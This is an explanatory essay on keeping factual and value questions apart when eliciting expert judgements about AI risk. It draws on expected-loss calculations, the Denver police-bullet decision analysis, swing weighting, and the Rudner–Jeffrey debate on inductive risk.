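# Separating factual questions from value questions when eliciting input on AI risk

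## What separates a factual question from a value question

Decisions about risk require two kinds of judgement. Someone has to estimate what will happen, for example how likely a reactor is to leak, how many people a chemical will make ill, or whether an AI system will help a criminal carry out a cyberattack. Someone also has to judge how much those outcomes matter and how much danger is worth accepting for a benefit. Risk analysts have argued since at least the 1970s that these tasks should be separate, and in 1983 a US National Research Council report, usually called the Red Book, recommended that regulatory agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between them.

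The same issue now arises for AI. Many of the harms people worry about have no history from which to calculate a rate, so much of the evidence consists of experts' answers to survey questions. How those answers can be used depends on whether the experts were asked a factual question or a value question.

### The basic terms

Elicitation is a structured way to collect people's judgements, usually as numbers with reasons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a format called a Delphi study to elicit judgements from 272 AI experts. For each AI risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They could also give reasons, and over three rounds they saw the other experts' answers and could revise their own.

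A factual question is about what is true or will happen, and evidence or events could settle it. "Will an AI-assisted cyberattack cause more than $100 billion of damage before 2031?" is a factual question, even though nobody can answer it with confidence today. A value question is about how good or bad an outcome is, what people should do, or how much risk to accept. "How large a chance of such an attack should a company accept to release a useful model?" is a value question because data on cyberattacks alone could not answer it.

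The answer to a mixed question depends on both a factual estimate and a value judgement, which can't be separated afterwards. "How serious is the risk of AI cyberattacks?" is a mixed question. One person may answer "very" because attacks seem likely, another because even a small chance of one seems intolerable. In a subtler case, Saeri and colleagues asked experts in a survey how responsible various actors were for addressing each risk, and defined responsibility as a blend of capability (who can act), obligation (who should act) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). An expert who rates a cloud-computing provider as "minimally responsible" may believe that the provider can do little, or that it could do a lot but shouldn't have to. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about these components separately. They describe disagreement over who is vulnerable to AI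 risks as "largely empirical" and disagreement over who is responsible as "largely normative" (about values).

These questions feed into two activities, risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how large harms are. Risk management means choosing what to do about a risk, given the assessment and other social, economic and political concerns. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example of risk assessment. It synthesises scientific evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its *International AI safety report 2026* page. A company that reads such evidence and delays a model is doing risk management.

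An acceptable-risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must stop or change an activity, involves both a value question and a factual one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Setting that number is a value judgement, while whether an aircraft meets it is a factual question.

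Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer applies specified safeguards, and nobody has to state a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for ruling out "severe harm" without defining it further, and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Until a company does that, outsiders cannot tell whether it released a model because it thought the risk was low or because it was willing to accept a high risk.

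### Expected loss

The standard way to combine the two kinds of judgement comes from expected utility theory. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* gives the procedure: take an option, list the outcomes it could lead to, put a value on each, estimate how likely each is, multiply each value by its probability, add up the products, and then do the same for the other options and compare. Applied to a risky activity, this gives

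expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome if the activity goes ahead and each L is the loss that someone assigns to that outcome. The decision-maker compares the sum with the benefit forgone by not going ahead, and proceeds if the benefit is larger.

The probabilities are factual. Most of the value judgements are about the losses, though each loss also has a factual part. How many people would die or how much property would burn is a factual question, while how bad that would be is a value question. The benefit also has two parts, a forecast of what people would gain and a judgement of what the gain is worth.

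Even the choice of unit can change whether a risk appears to have fallen. In *Risk*, a guide written for a National Research Council committee, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff cites a comparison of US coal mines with those of 30 years earlier. The later mines had far fewer accidental deaths per ton of coal but slightly more per employee. The two measures moved in different directions because each miner now dug more coal. Both figures are correct, but a national planner who needs a given amount of coal has reason to prefer the first, and a union leader the second.

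The rule for comparing the totals is a value choice. Suppose one technology kills ten people every year, and another kills nobody in most years but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. As Fischhoff observes, comparing them by expected deaths treats a steady toll and a rare catastrophe alike, and someone who considers the second technology far worse has made no error of fact or arithmetic.

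Ziosi and colleagues list several other rules, including the principle of making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures and more than one measure of success. They consider cost-benefit analysis, which is closely related to the formula above, poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty. The formula is still the clearest way to see how each input affects the decision.

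Suppose a company must decide whether to release an AI model that would bring a benefit of $150 million but might also cause a week-long failure of hospital computer systems across a country. Three advisers, Ana, Ben and Carla, accept the same rule and the same estimate of the benefit.

| Adviser | Chance of the harm | Loss assigned to it | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | $10 billion | $200 million | Hold back |
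| Ben | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | Release |
| Carla | 2% | $5 billion | $100 million | Release |

Ben and Carla give the same verdict for different reasons. If new safety tests persuade Ben that the chance is really 2%, his expected loss doubles and he joins Ana (anything above 1.5% is enough). The same tests wouldn't change Carla's vote, because she already believed the chance was 2%. She would need to believe it was above 3%, and even then she and Ana would disagree about how bad the harm is. To address that disagreement, they would need to discuss how much it is worth to avoid a week of disrupted hospitals. It is also worth checking whether Carla is imagining fewer deaths than Ana, because if she is, part of their dispute is factual and evidence about the size of the harm would help. A poll that asked only "release or hold back?" would record two votes to one but not the reasons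 behind them.

Real disputes about AI can be separated into factual and value questions in much the same way. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast said about AI risk. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. For example, they compare the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ on two causal questions, whether the gains will go mostly to a few people and whether displacement will correct itself without deliberate policy. They also differ on two value questions, whether the transition is desirable given its harm to social stability and whether it warrants urgent action even if people benefit on average.

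Across the whole debate on existential risk from AI, Koçak and colleagues found that causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements (those that do not depend on another disagreement), while evaluations made up only 11%. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, although that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. So a large share of the disagreement over existential risk is factual in the sense used here, but some of the forecasts concern events that would settle the matter too late. Podcast guests arguing about extinction have little reason to disagree about whether it is bad, so a dispute about how much risk to run for a particular benefit, like the one between Ana and Carla, might show a different mix.

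### Why separate them

The usual case for separation rests on competence, legitimacy and the ability to check forecasts.

The competence argument is that knowing a lot about a danger does not qualify anyone to say how much of it other people should bear. Stoto (1982), in *What to Do When the Experts Disagree*, argues from comparative advantage that engineers and scientists are better than others at saying how safe a facility is, but no better at deciding whether it is safe enough. Conversely, knowing exactly how much she would pay to avoid a gas explosion gives a resident no special insight into how gas disperses. Dietz (2013), in *Bringing values and deliberation to science communication*, says a good decision should be competent about both facts and values, and he does not assume that one group of people will supply both.

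Legitimacy concerns who has the right to make the value judgement. In *Risk and Trust* (1986), Thomas McGarity, a law professor writing about US regulators, points out that assessors rarely have enough data and fill the gaps with "professional judgment", which often amounts to a belief about the best policy. He then asks whose policy it should be, and argues that in a democracy the people who make policy should be accountable to the public. A value judgement hidden in a technical estimate, he argues, avoids this accountability. His example is the 10% discount rate (the rate at which a calculation shrinks future benefits) that the White House budget office required agencies to use. The choice of rate could decide whether a regulation looked worthwhile, but expertise offered almost no basis for choosing it, and there had been no public debate about it until shortly before he wrote.

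The third argument is that people can check a forecast only if it is kept separate from value judgments. "The risk is low" means different things to different people, as Stoto notes, so no outcome can show it to be wrong. He would rather hear an expert say that the best guess is ten deaths a year, with a 90% probability that the true figure lies between one and a hundred. Claims that seem precise can also be vague. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, by the sociologist Allan Mazur with Marino and Becker, quotes a scientist's claim that supersonic aircraft would reduce stratospheric ozone by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would make that true.

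Stoto's own case shows why explicit estimates are useful. In the 1970s a company wanted to build a terminal for liquefied natural gas at Point Conception in California, and three studies of the danger produced different estimates. Because the studies stated their assumptions, Stoto could find out why. The federal energy regulator had counted only ship accidents, while the other two studies had also included the transfer and storage of the gas. The regulator had also assumed a 0.25% chance that any given person caught in a cloud of leaked gas would ignite it, while the company's consultants had assumed 10%. Both ignition figures were guesses, since nobody had hard data. Still, a policymaker who knows that the studies differ by a factor of forty on one input can ask for more work on it. If the three reports had given only a verdict of "safe enough" or "not safe enough", she would not have known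 what to follow up.

### Whether the line is clean

Separating factual questions from value questions assumes that people can tell them apart, which many philosophers doubt. John Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, grants that some cases are clear: "Electrons have negative charge" is factual, and "torturing children is a bad thing to do" is evaluative. But he thinks that much of the language people use for things they care about both describes and evaluates. Someone who says "The United States is a violent country" is reporting something about murder rates and also criticising the country.

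A scientist can try to remove the criticism from a word like "violent" by defining it, for instance by calling a child violent if he commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. Dupré replies that this definition interests people only because they already care about violence, and that a score alone gives nobody a reason to act. AI risk has many such terms, including "dangerous capability", "misuse" and "safe". Fischhoff favours carefully separating facts from values but concedes that the separation can never be complete, because how people define the problem strongly influences the answer.

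Mazur argues that total separation of facts from values, which critics call impossible, is unnecessary. He argues that it is enough to separate blatant value statements from statements of fact. Values can stay mixed in with the facts if all the contending parties share them or if they are too subtle to affect the practical decision. In his example of a nuclear power plant, the factual question is how many cancers a year the plant will cause in the exposed population, and the value question is how many cancers a year people should accept in exchange for the electricity. The word "cancer" is hardly neutral, but it distorts neither question because both sides want fewer cancers.

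Mazur also tried this out in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York, acting as a go-between for Marino and Becker, who opposed the lines, and four experts who thought the lines harmless. In their first list of facts, the opponents asserted that the electromagnetic fields "can cause biological effects", which nobody could ever disprove. After a round of criticism, they claimed instead that people exposed to a specified type of line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, nervous function and behaviour, and they named measures such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the pro-line experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge and suggested improvements, and the fourth did not comment. The exchange also revealed that one expert did not hold a view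 that Marino and Becker had attributed to him for years.

That is one case, and Mazur was judging his own experiment, which he later wrote up with two of the disputants. Still, it suggests that hostile experts can produce a testable question without first agreeing about values or solving the philosophical problem. But the pro-line experts then declined to debate the question in public, some because they expected the publicity to hurt their side.

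How far Mazur's relaxed standard goes for AI depends on how much the parties already agree on. A count of deaths embeds a value judgement that almost nobody in the AI debate would contest, but a severity scale embeds many more because it ranks different kinds of harm on common levels. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and authoritarian lock-in (a dictatorship that nobody can remove) each counted as "catastrophic". They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. An expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe has either accepted those equivalences or substituted others without saying so. People disagree about the equivalences enough to change which risks look worst, so even Mazur's standard would require a separate question about them.

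## The basic method: experts estimate, stakeholders weigh

When an organiser asks about facts and values separately, somebody still has to turn the two sets of answers into a decision. Decision analysts often do this with multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. In its simplest form, experts estimate how each option performs on each criterion, stakeholders say how much each criterion should count, and an analyst combines the two. Governments have used it for decisions as large as where to bury nuclear waste. The classic case is about which bullets police should use.

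### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change their handgun ammunition. They said the conventional round-nosed bullet had too little "stopping effectiveness", meaning that a person hit by one might still shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Its supporters said it flattened on impact, so it penetrated and ricocheted less and stopped people more reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that it was just an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet and caused far more injury.

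Police forces across the US were having the same argument, and some of it was about whether the bullets complied with international rules of war rather than what injuries they caused. According to *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a US federal report, opponents of the new bullets said those rules prohibited them. Supporters answered that the rules allowed only fully jacketed bullets, so the traditional police bullet violated the rules too.

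Denver held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, saw that people were arguing for particular bullets without separating what a bullet should achieve from what each bullet would do. In this report's terms, they were all answering a mixed question. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts that policymakers had ended up making poor judgments about ballistics, while the ballistics experts were making judgments about policy.

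Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet. Their answers produced three criteria: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each criterion.

In the ratings, serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends more on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet that made a wide but shallow wound could do well on all three criteria. The ratings therefore undermined the idea that a bullet that stops people better must also injure them more.

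The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested counting them equally. They combined the equal weights with the experts' ratings and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

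The new bullet resolved only part of the value dispute. It beat the old one on every criterion, so nobody who cared about those three things, in whatever proportion, had a reason to keep the old one. But Dawes adds in a footnote that eight bullets were on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one. The choice among those eight depended on the weights, and the psychologists had suggested the equal weights.

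Equal weights are also a value judgement. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost the same, so giving each of the three criteria a third of the weight gave harm as a whole about two-thirds. That may be the right balance for a police force, but a police union might have argued for a different one.

*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) summarises the general lessons Adelman later drew from Denver and similar cases. He thought technical experts should be responsible for factual judgements and policymakers for value judgements. He treated the final choice as a third kind of judgement that integrates the other two, and he wanted analysts to make the integration explicit with a quantitative model. By that standard Denver was an imperfect success, since the policymakers supplied the criteria but never managed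 to supply the weights.

*Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (Hammond, Harvey and Hastie, 1992) makes a broader claim. They argue that science often has little effect on policy because people overlook existing methods for coping with uncertainty in scientific judgement. Without explicit methods, they say, people fail to separate fact from value, which wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes. Denver fits this well, because both sides had been consulting ballistics experts before Hammond and Adelman arrived. But it is one case, and the account of its success comes from the two people who ran it.

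### Adding up the scores

The usual model is additive. Each option gets a score on each criterion, and its total is

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is the option's score on one criterion and each w is the weight of that criterion, a number saying how much a given change on it matters compared with a given change on another. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a government is choosing between two policies for new AI models. Under licensing, a regulator tests every model before release. Under auditing, the developer hires an outside firm to do the tests. The stakeholders judge the policies by the number of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks each year and the delay before people can use a new model. Experts estimate that licensing would lead to 4 attacks a year and an 8-month delay, and that auditing would lead to 10 attacks a year and a 3-month delay.

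Attacks and months of delay can't be added together because they are in different units, so the analyst converts both to a scale from 0 to 100. For example, 20 attacks a year and a 10-month delay might each score 0, while no attacks and no delay each score 100. Scores change linearly between these endpoints.

| Policy | Attacks a year | Score on attacks | Delay | Score on delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
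| Licensing | 4 | 80 | 8 months | 20 |
| Auditing | 10 | 50 | 3 months | 70 |

Using straight lines to convert attacks and months into scores is a value judgement, because they make a fall from 20 attacks to 19 worth the same as a fall from one to none. Some people would disagree with that. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, call this conversion a "partial value function", because it gives the value of an option's performance on one criterion. So the experts should estimate the attacks and the months, and the stakeholders should at least approve the conversion into scores.

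### Why weights need a range

When stakeholders are asked to weigh safety against speed, the question should state how much of each is at stake, because the answer should depend on those amounts. If asked only "How important is safety compared with speed?", most people would probably say that safety matters more, but far fewer would delay every new model by ten months to prevent one attack in a century.

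Swing weighting deals with this by asking about a specific change on each criterion. The 2024 UK government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats it as the critical element of the method, because it accounts for both the importance of each criterion and the gap between the best and worst performance on it.

In the example, each stakeholder imagines a policy that is as bad as possible on both criteria, with 20 attacks a year and a 10-month delay. She picks which criterion she would rather move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and she scores the other swing relative to it. The analyst divides each score by the total to get the weights.

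A hospital director gives the swing in attacks 100 points and the swing in delay 50, so her weights are two-thirds and one-third. A software founder values the two swings equally, so his weights are one-half each. Both accept the same estimates, but their different weights reverse the ranking of the policies. Licensing gets 60 points and auditing about 57 with the director's weights, compared with 50 and 60 with the founder's.

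It helps to translate the weights into value trade-offs, the term Keeney (2002) uses in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* for how much someone must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another. The director would accept a month's delay to prevent one attack a year, while the founder would accept only half a month. Licensing prevents six more attacks a year than auditing but takes five months longer. The director would accept up to six months' delay to prevent those attacks, so she prefers licensing, but the founder would accept only three, so he prefers auditing. They would probably find it easier to argue about how much delay to accept for each attack prevented than about whether safety deserves a weight of 67%.

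The trade-offs also show why a weight can't be interpreted without its range. Suppose the analyst had drawn the scales to cover only the gap between the two policies, from 4 to 10 attacks and from 3 to 8 months. The founder's values would be the same, but the swing in attacks would be worth three months of delay to him and the swing in delay would be five months, so his weight on attacks should fall from 50% to 37.5%. If he kept it at 50% because he thinks "safety and speed are equally important", the formula would score the policies as tied, even though he clearly prefers one.

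### When the value dispute can stay open

Licensing scores higher when the weight on attacks is above 62.5%, and auditing scores higher below that. An analyst can find out which disagreements affect the choice of policy by checking how the result changes with the weights, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. Two stakeholders who gave attacks weights of 65% and 90% would disagree a lot about values, but both would choose licensing.

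Sometimes adding a new option makes the best choice the same across the whole range of weights. Suppose the regulator could hire more testers and promise a decision within two months, and experts expect this "fast licensing" to lead to 6 attacks a year.

| Policy | Score on attacks | Score on delay | Director's total | Founder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Auditing | 50 | 70 | 57 | 60 |
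| Fast licensing | 70 | 80 | 73 | 75 |

Fast licensing scores higher than auditing on both criteria, so it ranks above auditing under any set of weights. Analysts say it dominates auditing, as the new bullet dominated the old one in Denver. The director and the founder can both drop auditing without settling how much a month's delay matters.

Stakeholders could still disagree about the fast version of licensing. Ordinary licensing prevents two more attacks a year, and anyone who puts more than about 86% of the weight on attacks would prefer it. The fast version's dominance over auditing also depends on the estimates being right. If hurried tests missed so much that attacks under the fast version reached 11 a year, auditing would be better on that criterion, and the choice between them would again depend on values.

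Dawes gives a more general reason not to worry too much about exact weights. Different weights often produce similar totals. For example, if two criteria are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.8 with a total that counts the second double. Dawes was writing mostly about predictions, such as which students would do well in graduate school, and notes that the result seems to hold as long as the criteria aren't negatively correlated.

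In policy disputes, the criteria are often negatively correlated. Once an analyst removes the dominated options from a two-criterion comparison, any remaining option that is better than another on one criterion is worse on the other. If the correlation between the criteria were −0.8, Dawes's two totals would be uncorrelated. The analyst therefore needs to check in each case whether the ranking is robust to the choice of weights. Robustness is least likely among the options that are hardest to choose between.

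### Limits and replies

Someone chooses the criteria and options before anyone gives a score or a weight, and that choice can matter more than the weights. The three Denver criteria covered what happens after an officer fires, so a citizen mainly concerned with how often officers fired could not express that through the weights. In the AI example, no criterion covers who would gain market power from licensing, and no option keeps the riskiest models off the market entirely.

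People also forget criteria that they care about. Morton and Fasolo report experiments in which people who were asked to list their objectives named only about half of those they later recognised as relevant when shown a list. Analysts therefore often prompt people with a checklist. Another method, value-focused thinking, starts with what people want and only then looks for options. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research in which organisations made better decisions when they considered a wider set of criteria. These methods work well against forgetfulness but do less to stop an organiser who would rather keep a criterion off the list.

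A deeper worry is that people may have no stable weights and instead make them up when asked. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that Morton and Fasolo describe, people chose between two jobs, one with a shorter commute and the other with more social contact. When their imagined current job had a very short commute and little social contact, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute. When it had a long commute and plenty of social contact, only 33% did. The two jobs were the same each time, but people gave more weight to whatever they stood to lose.

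Insensitivity to quantity is an even more direct problem for swing weighting. In other studies, people were willing to pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. Someone who responds like that might give the same weight to preventing 20 cyberattacks as to preventing two, so carefully stating the range would achieve little.

Decision analysts generally reply that these findings are a reason to ask more carefully. An analyst can ask about the same trade-off in several ways, show people where their answers conflict and let them revise. She can also accept rough answers, since knowing only that one swing matters more than another, or having a range instead of an exact number, may be enough to eliminate some options. Morton and Fasolo acknowledge that the right practice is not always clear. For instance, some analysts describe options as changes from the status quo and others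 measure them against doing nothing, and it isn't obvious which better captures what people want. The reply seems good enough when the choice stays the same across a wide range of weights, but weak when shifting the weights by a few percentage points would change it.

Additive scoring also assumes that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. For this reason, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for UK civil servants, calls such methods "compensatory". Someone who thinks that no increase in speed could justify a certain kind of harm will reject the formula, whatever the weights. An analyst can accommodate her by removing every option that exceeds an acceptable-risk threshold before scoring the rest, but somebody has to set the threshold. The formula also assumes that criteria don't interact, so it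 can't represent a case where quick access to a model is worth much less if the model is unsafe. Analysts can test whether an additive formula suits people's preferences, and redefine the criteria if it does not.

Many people dislike making such trade-offs explicit. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a committee at the University of Oregon use a points system to divide cuts in fellowships among departments, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that it could not defend cuts made by intuition. The points system didn't spare departments the cuts, but it let them see the reasons for them.

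The method also relies on experts to judge each criterion separately, which they may fail to do. People who think an option is good or bad overall tend to score it accordingly on every criterion, which psychologists attribute to an "affect heuristic". In Denver, how far the bullets penetrated explained why the ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders matched closely. Without such an explanation, an analyst could not easily tell whether two criteria are really related or the experts just dislike the option. Morton and Fasolo hoped that scoring criteria one at a time would reduce the problem, but knew of no evidence on whether it does.

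## How value judgements enter factual estimates

In Denver, the ballistics experts rated the bullets and the policymakers chose the criteria. That division works only if the ratings are free of value judgements, and many philosophers of science doubt that expert estimates can be. Even honest experts answering a question that sounds factual may have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to assert something, which can depend on how bad a mistake would be. The question may also use a word, such as "harm", that contains a value judgement. Asking for probabilities solves much of the problem of deciding when evidence is strong enough, but doesn't remove value judgements from the wording.

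### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic statement of the first problem. He thought earlier critics of value-free science had relied on weak points, for instance that scientists choose topics they care about or let their biases affect their work. A defender could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts, and that a perfect scientist would have no biases. Rudner wanted an argument that applied to the perfect scientist too:

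1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Richard Rudner compared two hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People would want much stronger evidence for the first because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk, and it matters more when the mistake would be worse.

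Rudner did not give a formula for how strong the evidence should be, but one follows from the expected-loss rule. Suppose a regulator must treat a chemical as either harmful or harmless. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, C1 the cost of a false alarm (restricting a harmless chemical) and C2 the cost of a miss (allowing a harmful one). Correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the chemical as harmful then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C1, and treating it as harmless has an expected cost of pC2. The regulator should treat it as harmful when

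(1 − p)C1 < pC2, which means p > C1/(C1 + C2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Ben's 1.5% threshold for holding back the AI model fits the same formula. A false alarm would cost the $150 million benefit, and a miss would cost $10 billion minus that benefit. The two costs total $10 billion, so the threshold is $150 million divided by $10 billion.

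This 5% is different from the 5% significance level that many scientists use, although Rudner rightly saw a value judgement in that convention too. The significance level limits how often a test reports a hazard when there is none, which is not the probability that a reported hazard is real. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 chemicals, ten of them harmful, and detects eight of the ten. At the 5% level it would also flag four or five of the 90 harmless ones, so more than a third of the chemicals it flagged would be harmless.

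The formula also shows why even a small probability of catastrophe can justify action against it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this principle to AI and considers the objection that it would prohibit almost anything, since anyone could block an activity by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply depends heavily on the probabilities, so it matters whether the experts who supply them have already factored in how bad the disaster would be.

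### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to act on those probabilities.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the doctor thinks using a contaminated batch is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, while the vet thinks it is 19 times as bad. The doctor should then throw the batch away if the chance of contamination is above 0.1%, and the vet should do so if it is above 5%. If a laboratory reports a 1% chance, the doctor should throw the batch away and the vet should use it. If the laboratory reported only "safe" or "unsafe", it would mislead one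 of them. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to both wouldn't help, because the vet would then waste good vaccine.

The same forecast about AI might go to a company, an insurer and a government, which may all have different thresholds for calling a risk serious. An expert who answers "yes, this is a serious risk" has applied her own threshold, which none of them knows. This is a strong argument for asking experts for probabilities.

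Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so she must still decide whether her evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. Someone can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about how confident she should be. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, which also needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. He also admitted that science textbooks don't follow his recommendation, since they list the laws of electrodynamics without giving a probability for each.

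Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, repeats Rudner's objection and writes that, to her knowledge, his critics have not addressed it, although Jeffrey did so on his last page. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. *Inductive risk* (2022) considers an idealised scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities. It concludes that she need not make value judgements in a way that undermines value-free science, but that in some cases she should.

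Jeffrey seems right about belief, but reporting a belief is an act, and an expert who is undecided between 1% and 3% still has to write something down. The high stakes are a good reason for her to spend another month on the question, but not to write 3%, because whoever uses the estimate will take the stakes into account again. Suppose she believes the risk is 2% but reports 6% to be safe, and an official stops any activity with a risk above 5% because he thinks allowing a harmful activity is 19 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. He will stop this activity, although a 2% risk is acceptable by his own values.

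Allowing for doubts about an estimate is mostly a factual task, even though those doubts can matter a great deal. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard assuming that its main argument is correct. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million. An expert can make that correction without asking how bad the disaster would be.

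### Choices inside a study

Rudner located the value judgement at the end of an inquiry, when the scientist accepts or rejects a conclusion. Douglas argues that similar judgements occur throughout, including when scientists record their data. In an influential study completed in 1978, researchers gave groups of rats three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and compared them with a control group. They examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other teams re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

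Somebody had to decide how to classify each doubtful slide. Counting too few as cancer would make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weaker regulation, while counting too many would lead to needless regulation. Douglas argues that choosing which error to avoid requires a judgement about harm to health and economic costs. The choice affected regulation in Maine, which weakened its water-quality standards after an industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides in the 1990s.

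Jeffrey's approach can partly help here too. Suppose a pathologist has 10 slides that clearly show cancer and 20 doubtful ones, each with a 30% chance of being cancer. If she must answer yes or no for each slide, she could report anything from 10 cases to 30, depending on how she treats the doubtful ones. If she records the probabilities instead, anyone can calculate an expected total of 16 and a range around it, and she no longer needs to decide whether a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

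But this requires someone to record the doubt at the time and be able to measure it. Douglas gives the example of studies that take causes of death from death certificates. The certificates are especially unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to account for it in the calculations. An expert who reads such a study years later may have no way to tell how much an early choice affected the result.

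Other choices determine which outcomes a study can detect. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, discusses a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, which predicted 20,585 fewer deaths over 20 years. The modellers divided drinkers into five wealth groups. With ten groups, the model could have shown whether the policy moved money from the poorest tenth of people to the next tenth, which some people would care about a lot. Even a perfect probability distribution for the number of deaths would not have revealed anything about that transfer.

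Douglas holds that values can help decide how much evidence to demand but can never replace evidence. That rule is reasonable for a pathologist who must answer yes or no. But an expert who reports a probability does not have to decide how much evidence is enough, so the rule leaves no role for values in choosing the number.

### Hedged claims and reporting categories

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, defends value-free advice without relying on experts having precise probabilities. He reconstructs the opposing argument as follows. To say anything useful for policy, scientists must accept or reject plain hypotheses while they are still uncertain, which requires them to decide what chance of error to tolerate. Their results therefore depend on choices that evidence and logic don't determine.

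Betz denies that scientists must accept or reject unhedged hypotheses. They can report a range, give results under several models, or say that an outcome is consistent with what they know. With the dioxin data, they could repeat the analysis with different readings of the slides and different significance levels, and publish all the results. Douglas objects that scientists must still judge whether such a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that they can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns", and that nobody thinks a policymaker needs a value judgement to rely on a claim that secure.

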